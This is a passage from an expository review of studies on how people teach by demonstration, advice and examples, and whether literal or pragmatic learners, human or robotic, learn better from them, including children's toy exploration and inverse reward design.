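*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used a faster and more complicated game than the coloured grid, which gave people few possibilities to convey and no time limit. Learners had eight seconds to steer a robot to one of four clusters of objects and collect the valuable ones. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Its shape showed whether its value was positive, zero or negative, and its colour showed how large the value was, but learners had to discover this. A teacher who could see the values watched each of the ten rounds. After each round, the teacher sent chat messages in some of the 164 pairs, and in the others played the round again while the learner watched.

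Teachers who demonstrated could make any move they liked, because their own scores did not count and both players' bonuses depended on the learner. They could have picked up a single object to show its value, or a bad one as a warning. Although they wanted to teach, most played for the highest score, much as naive teachers would. Their totals did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone with the values visible, and the rounds in which they scored less showed no clear teaching strategy.

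Time pressure may be one reason. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in *Communication in Action* that planning and reasoning about another mind are each demanding, and more so together. Their model describes a good demonstration but doesn't explain how people find one, and eight seconds is little time to do so. Playing normally was also a reasonable way to teach, because it showed the learner which objects a well-informed player would collect.

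Sumers and colleagues also varied what the teacher could see. Some teachers saw both the values and the learner's screen. Others saw only the values, so they did not know the colours and shapes of the objects in front of the learner.

| Teaching | Learner's average final score |
|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees colours and shapes | 100 |
| Chat, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees colours and shapes | 98 |
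| Demonstration, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, but the player sees the values | 168 |

Chat messages from teachers who could not see the colours and shapes were no better than having no teacher. Teachers who could see them gave general rules, such as "pink is high positive". The others could only describe positions and past moves, as in "top left corner is the best", which applies only to the round just finished because the objects move before the next one. Words for shapes made up 11.1% of what teachers wrote when they could see the shapes and 0.2% when they could not.

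Demonstrations did not suffer in this way, because the learner could connect the teacher's moves with the colours and shapes on its own screen without the teacher needing to know which features it was using. A pragmatic learner usually assumes that the teacher knows which possibilities it is considering, and this experiment shows how badly a willing teacher can do without that knowledge.

Shared vision did not make the chat teachers thorough either. Many told the learner immediately about the most valuable objects but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. Demonstrations, by contrast, taught learners to favour circles in general but not which circles were worth the most.

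### How many choices are pedagogic

A rough calculation puts some of these results on a common scale. Let b be the rate at which people who are not teaching make the most informative choice, and s the rate among people asked to teach. Suppose a share p of the teaching group's choices come from a perfect pedagogic teacher, who always makes the most informative choice, and the rest come from someone who makes it at rate b. Then s = p + (1 − p)b, which gives p = (s − b) ÷ (1 − b).

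| Task and informative choice | Rate when teaching | Baseline rate | Implied pedagogic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer way of arriving at a goal | 61% | 35% (people only doing the task) | 40% |
| Inside point in a corner of the rectangle | about 84% | 44% (random points) | about 70% |
| One short, one medium and one long line | nearly half | 18% (random cards) | about 35% |

These shares are estimates of choices, not people, so a share of 40% could mean that two people in five always teach perfectly or that everyone teaches imperfectly. The second reading is plausible, since even the T1 teacher on the ladder sometimes makes a less informative choice. The baselines also differ: *Showing versus Doing* had a group that was not teaching, while the baseline for the rectangles and lines comes from chance.

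In the lawn task, a learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher did best when between 27% and 78% of teachers were pedagogic. All three shares in the table fall within that range, though the range would differ in other tasks.

How closely people's teaching matches the model depends heavily on the task. People teach most like the model when they can choose freely from a small set of examples and know what the learner is considering. They teach this way less reliably when they have to carry out a task at the same time. Sumers and colleagues' demonstrators, who had only eight seconds a round, showed little sign of teaching this way.

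The experimenters also told the teachers in these tasks that they were teaching, and usually paid them to do it well. Their learners were other people, imagined learners or a virtual animal. Malik and colleagues' small pilot is closer to the household robot case, but its players also knew which robot would treat their actions as teaching. The people who were only doing the task are a better guide to how someone acts when she does not know that a machine is learning from her. On the coloured grid, an ordinary planning model explained their moves about as well as a model that gave weight to what an observer would believe.

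## Which learner does better with human teachers

People who try to teach succeed only some of the time, so expecting to be taught could help or hurt a learner. To find out which, researchers can record human teachers, give the same records to a literal and a pragmatic learner, and compare what each learns. Milli and Dragan did this with demonstrations and found no benefit from interpreting them pragmatically. Ouyang and Frank found a benefit with written examples, and Sumers and colleagues found one with advice.

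### The test on the coloured grid

Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from the experiment with coloured tiles, in which half of the 60 recruits expected a partner to learn from their moves. A robot watches one route and must infer which of the eight reward functions applied. It starts by assigning all eight equal probability, updates after every move, and then guesses the most probable one. Its score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

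The literal robot expects a player who only wants points. The pragmatic robot expects one who is also teaching, to whom a move is worth

r′ = r + κ · (rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

where r is the points the move earns and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. If κ is 5, raising that belief from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth one extra point to her.

With simulated teachers who followed this rule, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one. With real people, the pairs ranked as follows, from most to least accurate:

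1. Literal robot, people who were teaching
2. Pragmatic robot, people who were teaching
3. Literal robot, people who were only playing
4. Pragmatic robot, people who were only playing

In Milli and Dragan's theorem, the pragmatic robot with a pedagogic teacher ranks highest. The theorem assumes that this robot makes the best possible use of its teacher's behaviour, but it did not do so with real teachers. They point out that the observed ranking favours the literal robot even more than the theorem does, because the literal robot did better with both groups of people.

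The evidence for that stronger claim is thin. The pragmatic robot's shortfall with people who were teaching was not statistically significant. The difference that Milli and Dragan describe as significant is between the top and bottom pairs, which differ in both the robot and the people. It is safer to conclude that the pragmatic robot had no detectable advantage with people who were trying to teach, the people it was designed for. The score also counts only the robot's best guess, so it doesn't measure differences in confidence like the one on the lawn.

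### Why the pragmatic robot fell short

The result is surprising because the pedagogic model describes these teachers fairly well. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) tested it on the same routes. A model in which the demonstrator cares about the observer's beliefs fitted people's moves significantly better than an ordinary planner for seven of the eight reward functions when they were teaching, but for only one when they were just playing. Milli and Dragan took their models of people from this work.

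Milli and Dragan's first explanation is that some people in the teaching group were not really teaching. Each group had about 30 people. The naive model fitted 89.7% of those who were only playing (roughly 26 people) better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group (roughly 21 people). Milli and Dragan then simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the naive model otherwise. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

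In another model, each person switches between the two kinds of behaviour from move to move, acting pedagogically with probability α. A value of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best. The pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time when every simulated teacher had this value, but its accuracy fell to 90% when the simulated teachers had the values that fitted real individuals, which varied widely. This makes sense because someone who teaches on half of her moves gives the robot some deliberate signals on every route, while someone who never teaches gives it none.

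Later estimates also suggest that people differ widely. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues estimated how much each player on the coloured grid cared about the observer's beliefs. The average weight was 5.3 in the teaching group and 2.5 among people who were only playing. A weight of 5.3 means that taking an observer from no belief in the truth to certainty was worth about half the reward for reaching the goal. The standard errors imply standard deviations of about 7 and 4, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

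Differences between people explain only part of the result, however. In the simulations, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90% accuracy, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must depart from the model in other ways, and that these departures harm the literal robot less. They could not identify the departures, but they regard the literal robot's greater tolerance of them as a stronger reason to build it than doubt about how often people teach.

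The models' assumptions about noise may be part of the explanation. If one move leads to 2 points fewer than another, these models make it exp(−2/τ) times as likely, where τ is called the temperature. The literal observer of Ho and colleagues assumes a player with a temperature of 3, who makes the worse move about half as often as the better one. Their pragmatic observer assumes a teacher with a temperature of 1, who makes it 0.14 times as often. Leaving aside any value the move has for teaching, a careless step onto a dangerous tile is therefore almost four times as misleading to the pragmatic observer.

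Milli and Dragan say that they reused the parameters from that work. If their two robots also differed in this way, the literal robot may have been more robust partly because it was built to allow for more mistakes by the player, whether or not she was teaching. Giving both robots the same tolerance for mistakes would test this.

Another possible source of error is the assumption that the teacher knows exactly how each move will change the observer's beliefs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, and that a demonstrator's uncertainty about the observer could affect her behaviour in ways their model cannot explain. A teacher who isn't sure that her first visit to a safe tile showed the observer that it was safe might visit it again, or give up and move on to another colour.

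### Predicting people and inferring their goals

An obvious repair is to give the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people. But when the robot expected a blend of teaching and ordinary play, it predicted people's moves much better and inferred their goals no better. To explain how this can happen, Milli and Dragan distinguish two ways of scoring a model m on signals x₁, x₂ and so on, where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the goals behind them:

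- Predictive likelihood is the product of m(xᵢ | θᵢ) over all the cases. It measures how well the model predicts behaviour when the goal is known.
- Inferential likelihood is the product of m(xᵢ | θᵢ) · p(θᵢ) ÷ Σ m(xᵢ | θ) · p(θ), where the sum runs over all possible goals and p is the prior. It measures how much probability the learner gives to the right goals after seeing the behaviour.

The two scores disagree in their nine-case example, where the inaccurate model expects signal y too often under goal B.

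| Signal | Cases in the data | Belief in B with the accurate model | Belief in B with the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2, both with goal A | 0 | 0 |
| y | 3, one with A and two with B | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| z | 4, all with goal B | 1 | 1 |

The accurate model gives the nine signals a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. The inaccurate model gives them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, which is a quarter as high. The inaccurate model therefore predicts behaviour less well, but the learner finds the goal more often with it. With either model, the learner gets all six x and z cases right. On the three y cases, the accurate model leaves the learner with a tie, so it gets half of them right on average and scores 7.5 out of 9, or 83%. With the inaccurate model, the learner always guesses B, which is right in two of the three cases, so it scores 8 out of 9, or 89%.

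In this example, the model's error happens to offset a wrong prior. This cannot have happened on the coloured grid, because everyone played all eight reward functions once, so the robot's uniform prior was correct.

There is a simpler possible explanation for the grid. Bayes' rule compares how likely the same moves are under different goals, so any improvement in prediction that is equal for every goal cancels out. Suppose people dither near the start whichever colours are safe. A model that accounts for this will predict their moves much better, but the dithering carries no information about the colours. A small error in modelling how people behave when purple is dangerous, however, may barely affect the predictive score and still lead to the wrong guess.

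The blended model's results fit this explanation. Milli and Dragan found that mixing 1% of either model into the other made it far better at predicting the teachers' moves. People occasionally make a move to which one model assigns a probability of, say, one in a billion. If the other model assigns that move a probability of 1/4, a 1% blend raises it to about 1 in 400, which greatly improves the predictive score. But the blend doesn't help the robot choose between the eight reward functions if the move was about equally unlikely under all of them. Because such a small blend can improve the score so much, the good fit at α = 0.5 is also weak evidence that people taught on half of their moves.

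Milli and Dragan suggest fitting a model of people directly to inferential likelihood, but note that the sum over all possible goals makes this much harder. The sum has only eight terms on the coloured grid, so the grid would be a convenient place to try this. A designer would also need demonstrations whose true goals are known, which are easier to collect in a game than in someone's home.

### Human learners who expect a teacher

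Ho and colleagues also tested whether human observers learn better when they expect a teacher. They showed new participants the 464 routes that 58 people had taken across the coloured grid. Each participant watched one route and judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous. The researchers told only half of the participants that the player knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe. Two people saw each route under each set of instructions, for a total of 1,856 observers.

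Observers had 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the route came from someone who was teaching. Expecting a teacher multiplied the odds by 1.14, which was only just statistically significant. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a route from someone teaching would raise accuracy to about 82%, and expecting a teacher would raise it to about 77%. The observer experiment on the coloured grid in *Communication in Action* has the same design and almost identical statistics, so it appears to be the same experiment, not a replication.

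If the pragmatic assumption works as the theory predicts, expecting a teacher should help when the player is teaching and do harm when she is not. Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of this pattern, but they estimated only imprecisely how much the benefit differed between routes from players who were teaching and routes from players who were not. On the logarithmic scale of their analysis, the benefit of expecting a teacher was 0.13, while the difference between routes could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.18 to 0.36. The experiment therefore does not rule out some harm from expecting a teacher when the player was not teaching.

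The instructions also made people about 3.6 points more confident on a 100-point scale, again with no significant difference between the two kinds of route. A learner that becomes more confident whether or not its teacher is teaching faces the risk that Milli and Dragan describe, even if its accuracy doesn't fall. The small gain in accuracy may also have come simply from people watching more carefully when they heard that someone was trying to show them something, which would help with any route.

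In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues repeated the test with the game in which green tiles let players jump. Each of 320 people watched one player for 16 rounds and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Observers' odds of being right more than doubled when the player was teaching. Expecting a teacher made no detectable difference, though the estimate does not rule out a benefit as small as the one on the coloured grid. Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had little left to interpret, because there were only two possible answers instead of eight and the teachers' moves were already clear.

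They also gave the human routes to literal and pragmatic observer models. They describe their model as consistent with the small benefit that people got from expecting a teacher on the coloured grid. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Milli and Dragan's robots, which used the same demonstrations. The two analyses differ in ways that could matter. Ho and colleagues' simulated players make a random move 5% of the time, so no move is almost impossible. When Ho and colleagues compare their model with human observers, they also score the probability that it gives to the truth about each colour, whereas Milli and Dragan score one best guess among all eight reward functions.

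In both games, the learner benefited more from being taught by a person than from assuming that the person was teaching. According to the theory, this is because a pedagogic teacher plans her moves for a literal observer, so a literal observer can already understand most of what she is trying to show.

Assuming that a teacher chose the evidence matters more when the evidence is ambiguous on its own. As Ouyang and Frank recount, people guessing a rectangle from helpfully chosen points did worse if they thought the points were random. Two points in opposite corners identify a rectangle only if the learner thinks a teacher put them there.

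An experiment with children shows how this can mislead. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2012 study by Butler and Markman in which 4-year-olds saw an adult put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult seemed to do this by accident for one group, on purpose for a second, and after telling the child to watch for a third. The children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Those who had been told to watch made the most attempts to pick up paperclips. They had drawn a stronger conclusion from the demonstration, but it was false for their own blocks.

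### A learner built from people's examples

Ouyang and Frank's result is the most favourable to pragmatic learners, and their model of the teacher is also the most closely based on how people teach. They first looked at how their 39 participants taught rules about strings of text. People wrote between 1 and 13 examples for each rule, and often paired a string that fitted the rule with a slightly altered one that did not. For the rule "exactly five digits", someone might give 12345 as a correct example and then 1234 as an incorrect one.

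Ouyang and Frank measured this by grouping strings that differed by no more than two edits. Each person's examples formed 3.27 groups on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The groups usually began with a correct example (102 out of 130), which would not be true of random examples.

Ouyang and Frank's literal learner treats the strings as random and prefers short rules. Their pragmatic learner expects a teacher who writes for this literal learner and prefers fewer, shorter examples. Because it is impractical to consider every set of examples a teacher could write, the simulated teacher chooses among sets that people wrote, including extra sets that Ouyang and Frank collected for the wrong rules.

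A simplified case shows how this helps. One of the rules is that the text must be enclosed in brackets. The learner also considers two alternatives: that the text must start with an opening bracket, or that it must end with a closing one. In Ouyang and Frank's notation, the true rule takes eight characters and each alternative takes six. If each extra character divides a rule's prior probability by e (about 2.7), the literal learner starts out favouring the alternatives. If the teacher then gives only "(dog)", which fits all three rules, the literal learner gives the true rule a probability of 6%.

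The pragmatic learner also considers what else the teacher could have written. Someone teaching "starts with an opening bracket" could have written "(dog", which fits only that rule, and someone teaching "ends with a closing bracket" could have written "dog)". If these three strings are the only options and their lengths don't matter, the pragmatic learner's belief in the true rule is 18% for a teacher with α = 1. It is 60% for a teacher with α = 4, who favours the best example much more strongly.

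On the real examples, the pragmatic learner generally did better. In one case it gave the correct rule a probability of 0.8, while the literal learner gave it 0.25. At worst the two did equally well, which happened when α was 1, and when the literal learner was so tolerant of wrong labels that it learned little from any example. Ouyang and Frank find the advantage unsurprising because the pragmatic learner has a more accurate model of where its examples come from.

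The test was also easy because each learner had only three rules to choose from. When Ouyang and Frank gave the same examples to people, who could consider any rule, some thought that the five digits had to be in increasing order. Someone who sees 12345 and assumes that every detail was chosen for a reason could easily make that mistake. The artificial learners could not make it because increasing order was not one of their three rules.

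The literal learner was also a weak baseline. It resembles the learner in the interval game that only rules out intervals that don't fit the examples. In that game, nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from assuming only that the examples were drawn at random from inside the interval. Ouyang and Frank's comparison includes no learner that makes this simpler assumption, which might have produced some of the same gains as the teaching assumption.

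### Why the mushroom guides gave a different result

Sumers and colleagues also disagree with Milli and Dragan partly because the two papers compare the pragmatic learner with different literal learners. Sumers and colleagues' literal listener only follows an instruction, while Milli and Dragan's literal robot would learn something from it. Suppose the guide tells the learner to pick a spotted red mushroom when the patch also has a striped red one and a solid blue one. The two red mushrooms differ only in texture, so a person who prefers the spotted one probably values spots more than stripes. The robot could infer this from watching someone pick mushrooms by herself, so it doesn't need to assume that she is teaching.

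The nearest equivalent among the mushroom listeners is the pragmatic one that assumes a horizon of 1. It treats an instruction as the best choice for the visible patch and infers the feature values from that. It scored about a quarter of the way from the literal listener to the listener that infers the horizon, so comparing the horizon-inferring listener with this one instead of the literal one removes only about a quarter of its advantage.

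This listener is an imperfect stand-in, though, because it also has to interpret descriptions. Milli and Dragan's naive teacher has no equivalent of a description, since people don't say "green is +2" as a by-product of picking mushrooms. A listener that assumes a horizon of 1 expects every description to help with the visible patch, so it can go wrong when a guide describes a colour that isn't there. A closer equivalent would infer preferences from instructions in the same way but interpret descriptions literally.

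The studies differ in other ways too:

| | Coloured grid | Mushroom advice | Rules about text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher provides | A route | One utterance | A set of labelled examples |
| What the model lets her choose from | Up to four moves at every step | A short list of utterances | Sets of examples that people wrote |
| What the learner infers | One of eight reward functions | The values of six features | One of three rules |
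| What the literal learner does | Infers rewards as if the player only wants points | Follows instructions and believes descriptions | Rules out what does not fit, as if examples were random |
| Result for the pragmatic learner | Slightly worse, not significantly | Better | Better or level |

The options available to a teacher matter because a pragmatic learner reasons from what the teacher could have done instead. The mushroom guides chose from short menus of utterances, so they could look through the alternatives the listener assumed they had considered. A player making ten moves on an open grid has up to 4¹⁰ (more than a million) possible routes and cannot have compared them all.

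Errors in the model can also build up over a route. Suppose the pragmatic robot's model is slightly wrong about each move, and each error multiplies the odds of a false reward function over the true one by 1.2. After ten moves, those odds have grown by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. The same error about a single utterance would multiply the listener's odds of a false interpretation over the true one by only 1.2.

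All three studies used settings or examples drawn from their test data, so better tuning does not clearly explain the difference. But they tuned their models for different purposes. Ho and colleagues chose settings to make simulated routes resemble human ones, which is a predictive standard, and Milli and Dragan reused those settings. Sumers and colleagues chose the setting that worked best for the listener, which is closer to an inferential standard, but their pragmatic listener's lead over the literal one did not depend on that choice.

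## What a learner should conclude from what the teacher leaves out

A pragmatic learner compares what a teacher did with what she could have done, so it also learns from what she leaves out. Suppose an adult shows a child that a toy squeaks, and then stops. If the toy also had a light, a teacher who knew about it and wanted to help would have shown it too, so the omission is evidence against a light. If the adult had made the toy squeak by accident, the child would have no such evidence.

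Let p be the learner's belief that there is a light before the lesson, and m the probability that the teacher would leave the light out if there were one. Nobody can demonstrate a light that doesn't exist, so after the omission the learner's belief in the light is

p · m ÷ (p · m + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 1/2. If the squeak was accidental, m is 1 and the learner's belief that there is a light stays at 1/2. If the teacher always shows everything, m is 0 and the belief drops to 0. The pedagogic teacher T1 is between these extremes. A literal learner gives the light a probability of 1/2 after seeing only the squeak and 1 after seeing both the squeak and the light, so T1 leaves the light out one time in three. The pragmatic learner's belief therefore falls to 1/4. Further rounds of mutual reasoning lower it to 1/6, then 1/8.

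### One squeak and three hidden functions

In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested whether children reason this way. They gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling out a yellow tube made a squeak. The toy also had a light, a pad that played notes and a hidden mirror, none of them obvious.

The experimenter told 25 of the children that she would show them how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice. The other children formed three groups of 20. One group saw the same lesson, but the experimenter then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For another, she pretended that she had just found the toy and had made it squeak by accident. The last group saw no demonstration. She then left each child to play.

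| Average per child | Taught | Lesson broken off | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

On every measure, the taught group differed significantly from the average of the comparison groups. Shorter play does not fully explain why the taught children explored less widely, because they also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute. The children whose lesson broke off had heard the same words but had reason to think the experimenter might have had more to show.

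The lesson led the taught children to find about half a function fewer, on average, than the interrupted group. It is less clear whether it left them worse off than no lesson at all. Counting the squeaker, which they had been shown, they knew 1.72 functions on average. Children who saw no demonstration found an average of 1.15 functions besides the squeaker, so they knew more in total only if more than 57% of them also found the squeaker.

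A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, varied the audience for the lesson. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions when they were taught directly and 0.75 when they overheard a lesson to another child. They found 1.31 when they overheard a lesson to their parent, and 1.00 when they watched the experimenter make the toy squeak for her own amusement. Bonawitz and colleagues attribute these differences to what each audience already believes. A child can assume that another child knows as little about the toy as she does, so a teacher would show them both the same things. A lesson for an adult may leave things out for other reasons. Bonawitz and colleagues cannot entirely rule out that children paid less attention when the experimenter was talking to their parent.

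Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated part of this work with 148 preschoolers in Hungary and a new toy with four functions. Taught children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, and children whose lesson was interrupted found 1.34, almost exactly the figures from 2011. But the main comparison of functions found, between the taught group and three other groups, narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold of 0.025 (p = 0.044). The taught children did try significantly fewer kinds of action.

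In a new condition, children found the first function themselves before the adult said that this was how to play with the toy. These children found 1.09 other functions on average, not significantly fewer than children who played without any intervention. Pedagogical sampling could explain this, because the adult had not chosen which function came first, so her silence about other functions was weaker evidence that there were none. But Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in the two self-discovery groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function, so the children in those groups may have been keener to explore.

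### Teachers known to leave things out

If a teacher often leaves things out, m is high and the learner should read less into each omission. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, found that six-year-olds make this adjustment. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes how the researchers first let children discover everything a toy could do, then had them watch one puppet teach another a single function. The children rated the teacher as less helpful if the toy had three other functions than if it had only that one. In another experiment, the teacher went on to demonstrate one of a new toy's four functions. Children who knew that his first lesson was incomplete explored the new toy more broadly.

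Younger children find it harder to spot such a teacher. Gweon and Asaba (2018) found in *Order Matters* that 4- and 5-year-olds gave him a lower rating only if they had seen a fully informative teacher first. Gweon and Asaba suggest that children of this age have trouble thinking of what else the teacher could have shown. Yet the preschoolers in the squeaker experiments, most of them about the same age, limited their play after an incomplete lesson. Children may therefore start drawing conclusions from omissions before they can reliably tell which teachers' omissions are misleading.

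Adults adjust their estimates of how many functions a toy has according to how much the teacher usually shows. In *That'll Teach 'em*, Bass, Shafto and Bonawitz had adults watch videos of three teachers, each with a child and a toy that had four functions. One teacher showed the child all four, one showed a single function and encouraged the child to find the rest, and one showed nothing. Participants then imagined that one of these teachers had shown them one function of a new toy, and estimated how many functions it had in total.

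Bass and colleagues asked other people how many functions a typical toy has, and modeled the answers with a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of 3.2. If a teacher shows each function with probability q, a learner who has seen one function should expect the toy to have 1 + 3.2 × (1 − q) functions in total.

| What the teacher usually shows | q | Expected total | Participants' average |
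|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 1.0 | 1.92 |
| One function in four | 1/4 | 3.4 | 4.20 |
| Almost nothing | near 0 | 4.2 | 5.72 |

The estimates rise in the expected order, but all three are higher than the benchmark. The toy in the videos may have led participants to expect more functions than usual.

Omission can also suggest that something matters less. In another experiment, Bass and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 8, how important it was to know about the function the teacher demonstrated. The average rating was 5.52 when the teacher usually showed nothing and 4.56 when she usually showed everything, though the overall difference between the three groups was only marginally significant. If a teacher who usually shows nothing demonstrates only what matters, the functions she leaves out may exist but be less worth knowing.

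A teacher may also leave something out because she doesn't know about it. *Not by number alone* proposes a model in which people judge a teacher by how carefully she chose her demonstrations, given what she knew. On that view, a teacher who leaves out a function she never discovered hasn't chosen badly. But the learner still shouldn't conclude that the function isn't there.

### A reward function written without lava in mind

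Robot designers can be in the same position. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to cross grass and dirt to a target. She writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass where possible. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so she includes no penalty for it. A robot that maximises the reward she wrote may drive into the lava.

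Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and take into account the environment she wrote it for. They call this problem inverse reward design. Their model of Alice is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w\* is the set of weights that express what she really wants, w̃ is the set she wrote down, and M̃ is the training environment she had in view. The term φ(ξ) describes a route ξ by its features, such as how many tiles of each terrain it crosses, so w\* · φ(ξ) is the route's true value. E averages this value over the routes a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, and β measures how good a designer she is. In words, Alice is more likely to write a particular reward function the better it would make the robot behave, by her true standards, in the training environment. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work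 back from what she wrote to what she wants:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

Suppose the true value of a lava tile is either 0 or −10, with equal probability, and Alice has written 0. If the training environment has no lava, the robot behaves the same way there whichever number she writes. She is then equally likely to write 0 whether the true value is 0 or −10, so the robot still assigns −10 a probability of 1/2.

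Now suppose the training environment does have a lava tile on the shortest route, and going round it loses the robot 2 points. If β = 1 and Alice can write only 0 or −10, she would write 0 about 88% of the time if lava were harmless, but about once in 3,000 times if it were worth −10. When the robot reads 0, it now gives −10 a probability of about 0.04%.

So the same rule produces both readings of an omission. The missing penalty is strong evidence that lava is harmless if Alice designed for a place with lava in it, and no evidence if she didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method as a model of pragmatic interpretation, with the designer as the speaker. But the literal and pragmatic learners swap conclusions between the toy example and this one. A literal learner leaves open whether the toy has a light, while a pragmatic one infers that it doesn't. With the reward function,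 the literal robot, here the obedient kind, treats lava as harmless, while the pragmatic robot leaves the question open.

### From uncertainty to caution

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still drive into it. If a lava tile were equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average value would be 0, and a robot that maximised expected reward would treat it as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. Their robot samples reward functions that fit the evidence and picks a route that does well even under the worst of them. Taking the worst case separately for each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole route.

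They tested this in simulated grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. They measured how often a robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

- The robot could detect lava, but the training map contained none.
- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- The robot received only raw observations of 50 numbers, and the designer had fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target.
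- The reward depended on a classifier that had to label every tile as dirt, grass or target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their robot substantially outperformed the literal one. Their robot reliably avoided the problem in the first two versions, and the results with raw observations were similar. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

This is good evidence that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot. It is weaker evidence that the inference about the designer was responsible, because the literal robot lacked both that inference and the cautious planning. Lava was also the only new terrain and was always bad, so a robot that avoided all unfamiliar terrain might have scored as well. The measure did not include the downsides of caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid unfamiliar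 things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The rewards came from simulated designers, and the robot had exact information about which environment each reward was for.

They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system ask the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions that should tell it most about the true reward. They report that this version substantially outperformed the original method in test environments.

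### Clearing the kitchen table

The choice between the two readings depends on whether the teacher had the omitted case in mind. Suppose a woman tells her household robot at breakfast, "Clear the kitchen table and throw everything away, but keep the letters and the red folder." That afternoon the robot finds three other things on the table: a newspaper that was there when she spoke, a child's drawing that was not, and her purse, which was there but which she would hardly have thought she needed to mention.

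The formula for the toy also works here if p is the robot's prior probability that she wants an item kept, and m is the probability that she wouldn't mention the item if she did want it kept. The figures are invented.

| Item | Prior belief that she wants it kept | Chance she would not mention it if she did | Belief after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Drawing | 30% | 100% | 30% |
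| Purse | 99% | 95% | 99% |

The robot starts with the same belief about the newspaper and the drawing, but her silence is evidence only against the newspaper. The purse example shows that, for silence to count, the teacher must also have thought the case worth mentioning. People leave out what they expect a learner to know, and learners seem to like this. According to MIT News, Gweon and Laura Schulz, who led the omission research, found that children prefer teachers who don't spend time on what the children already know or could work out.

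The robot often will not know what she had in mind. If it thinks there is an even chance that the newspaper was on the table at breakfast, the chance that she would not have mentioned it even if she wanted it kept rises to 55%, and the robot's belief that she wants it kept is 19%. Whether that is low enough to throw the newspaper away depends on how bad a mistake would be. If throwing away something she wants is ten times as bad as leaving rubbish on the table, the robot should throw an item away only when this belief is below 1/11, or about 9%. It can then throw away a newspaper that it saw on the table at breakfast, but until it can ask her, it should keep the drawing and any newspaper that might have been put there later.

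She could also make her instruction clearer. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* shows how much wording matters with the example that children copy unnecessary steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". But her instruction already covered everything on the table, and she worded it before the drawing was there.

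## Pragmatic inference in trained agents and program synthesis

The models described so far choose between a few possible meanings, such as eight reward functions on the coloured grid or three rules about text. Their designers could list all of these meanings and most of what a teacher might do. A robot learning to move its arm has no list of possible demonstrations to compare, and a system that writes programs may have to choose between thousands of candidates. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups built pragmatic learners for these larger problems. Most outperformed the literal learners they were compared with, but some of those were weak baselines, and the researchers did not always mean the same thing by "pragmatic".

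### Two robots and three blocks

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, had one simulated robot teach another to arrange three coloured blocks. Each of the 35 goals specifies which blocks should be close together and which should sit on top of others. One demonstration can fit several goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are already close together and the teacher wants the blue one near the green one. If the teacher pushes blue to green, blue may also end up near red, and the learner cannot tell which goal the teacher intended. If the teacher instead moves green away from red and over to blue, the learner can identify the goal.

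Each robot learns a policy π, which gives the probability of taking action a in state s when pursuing goal g. To infer the goal of a demonstration d, a robot works out how likely it would have been to make the same moves itself under each goal:

P(g | d) ∝ P(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

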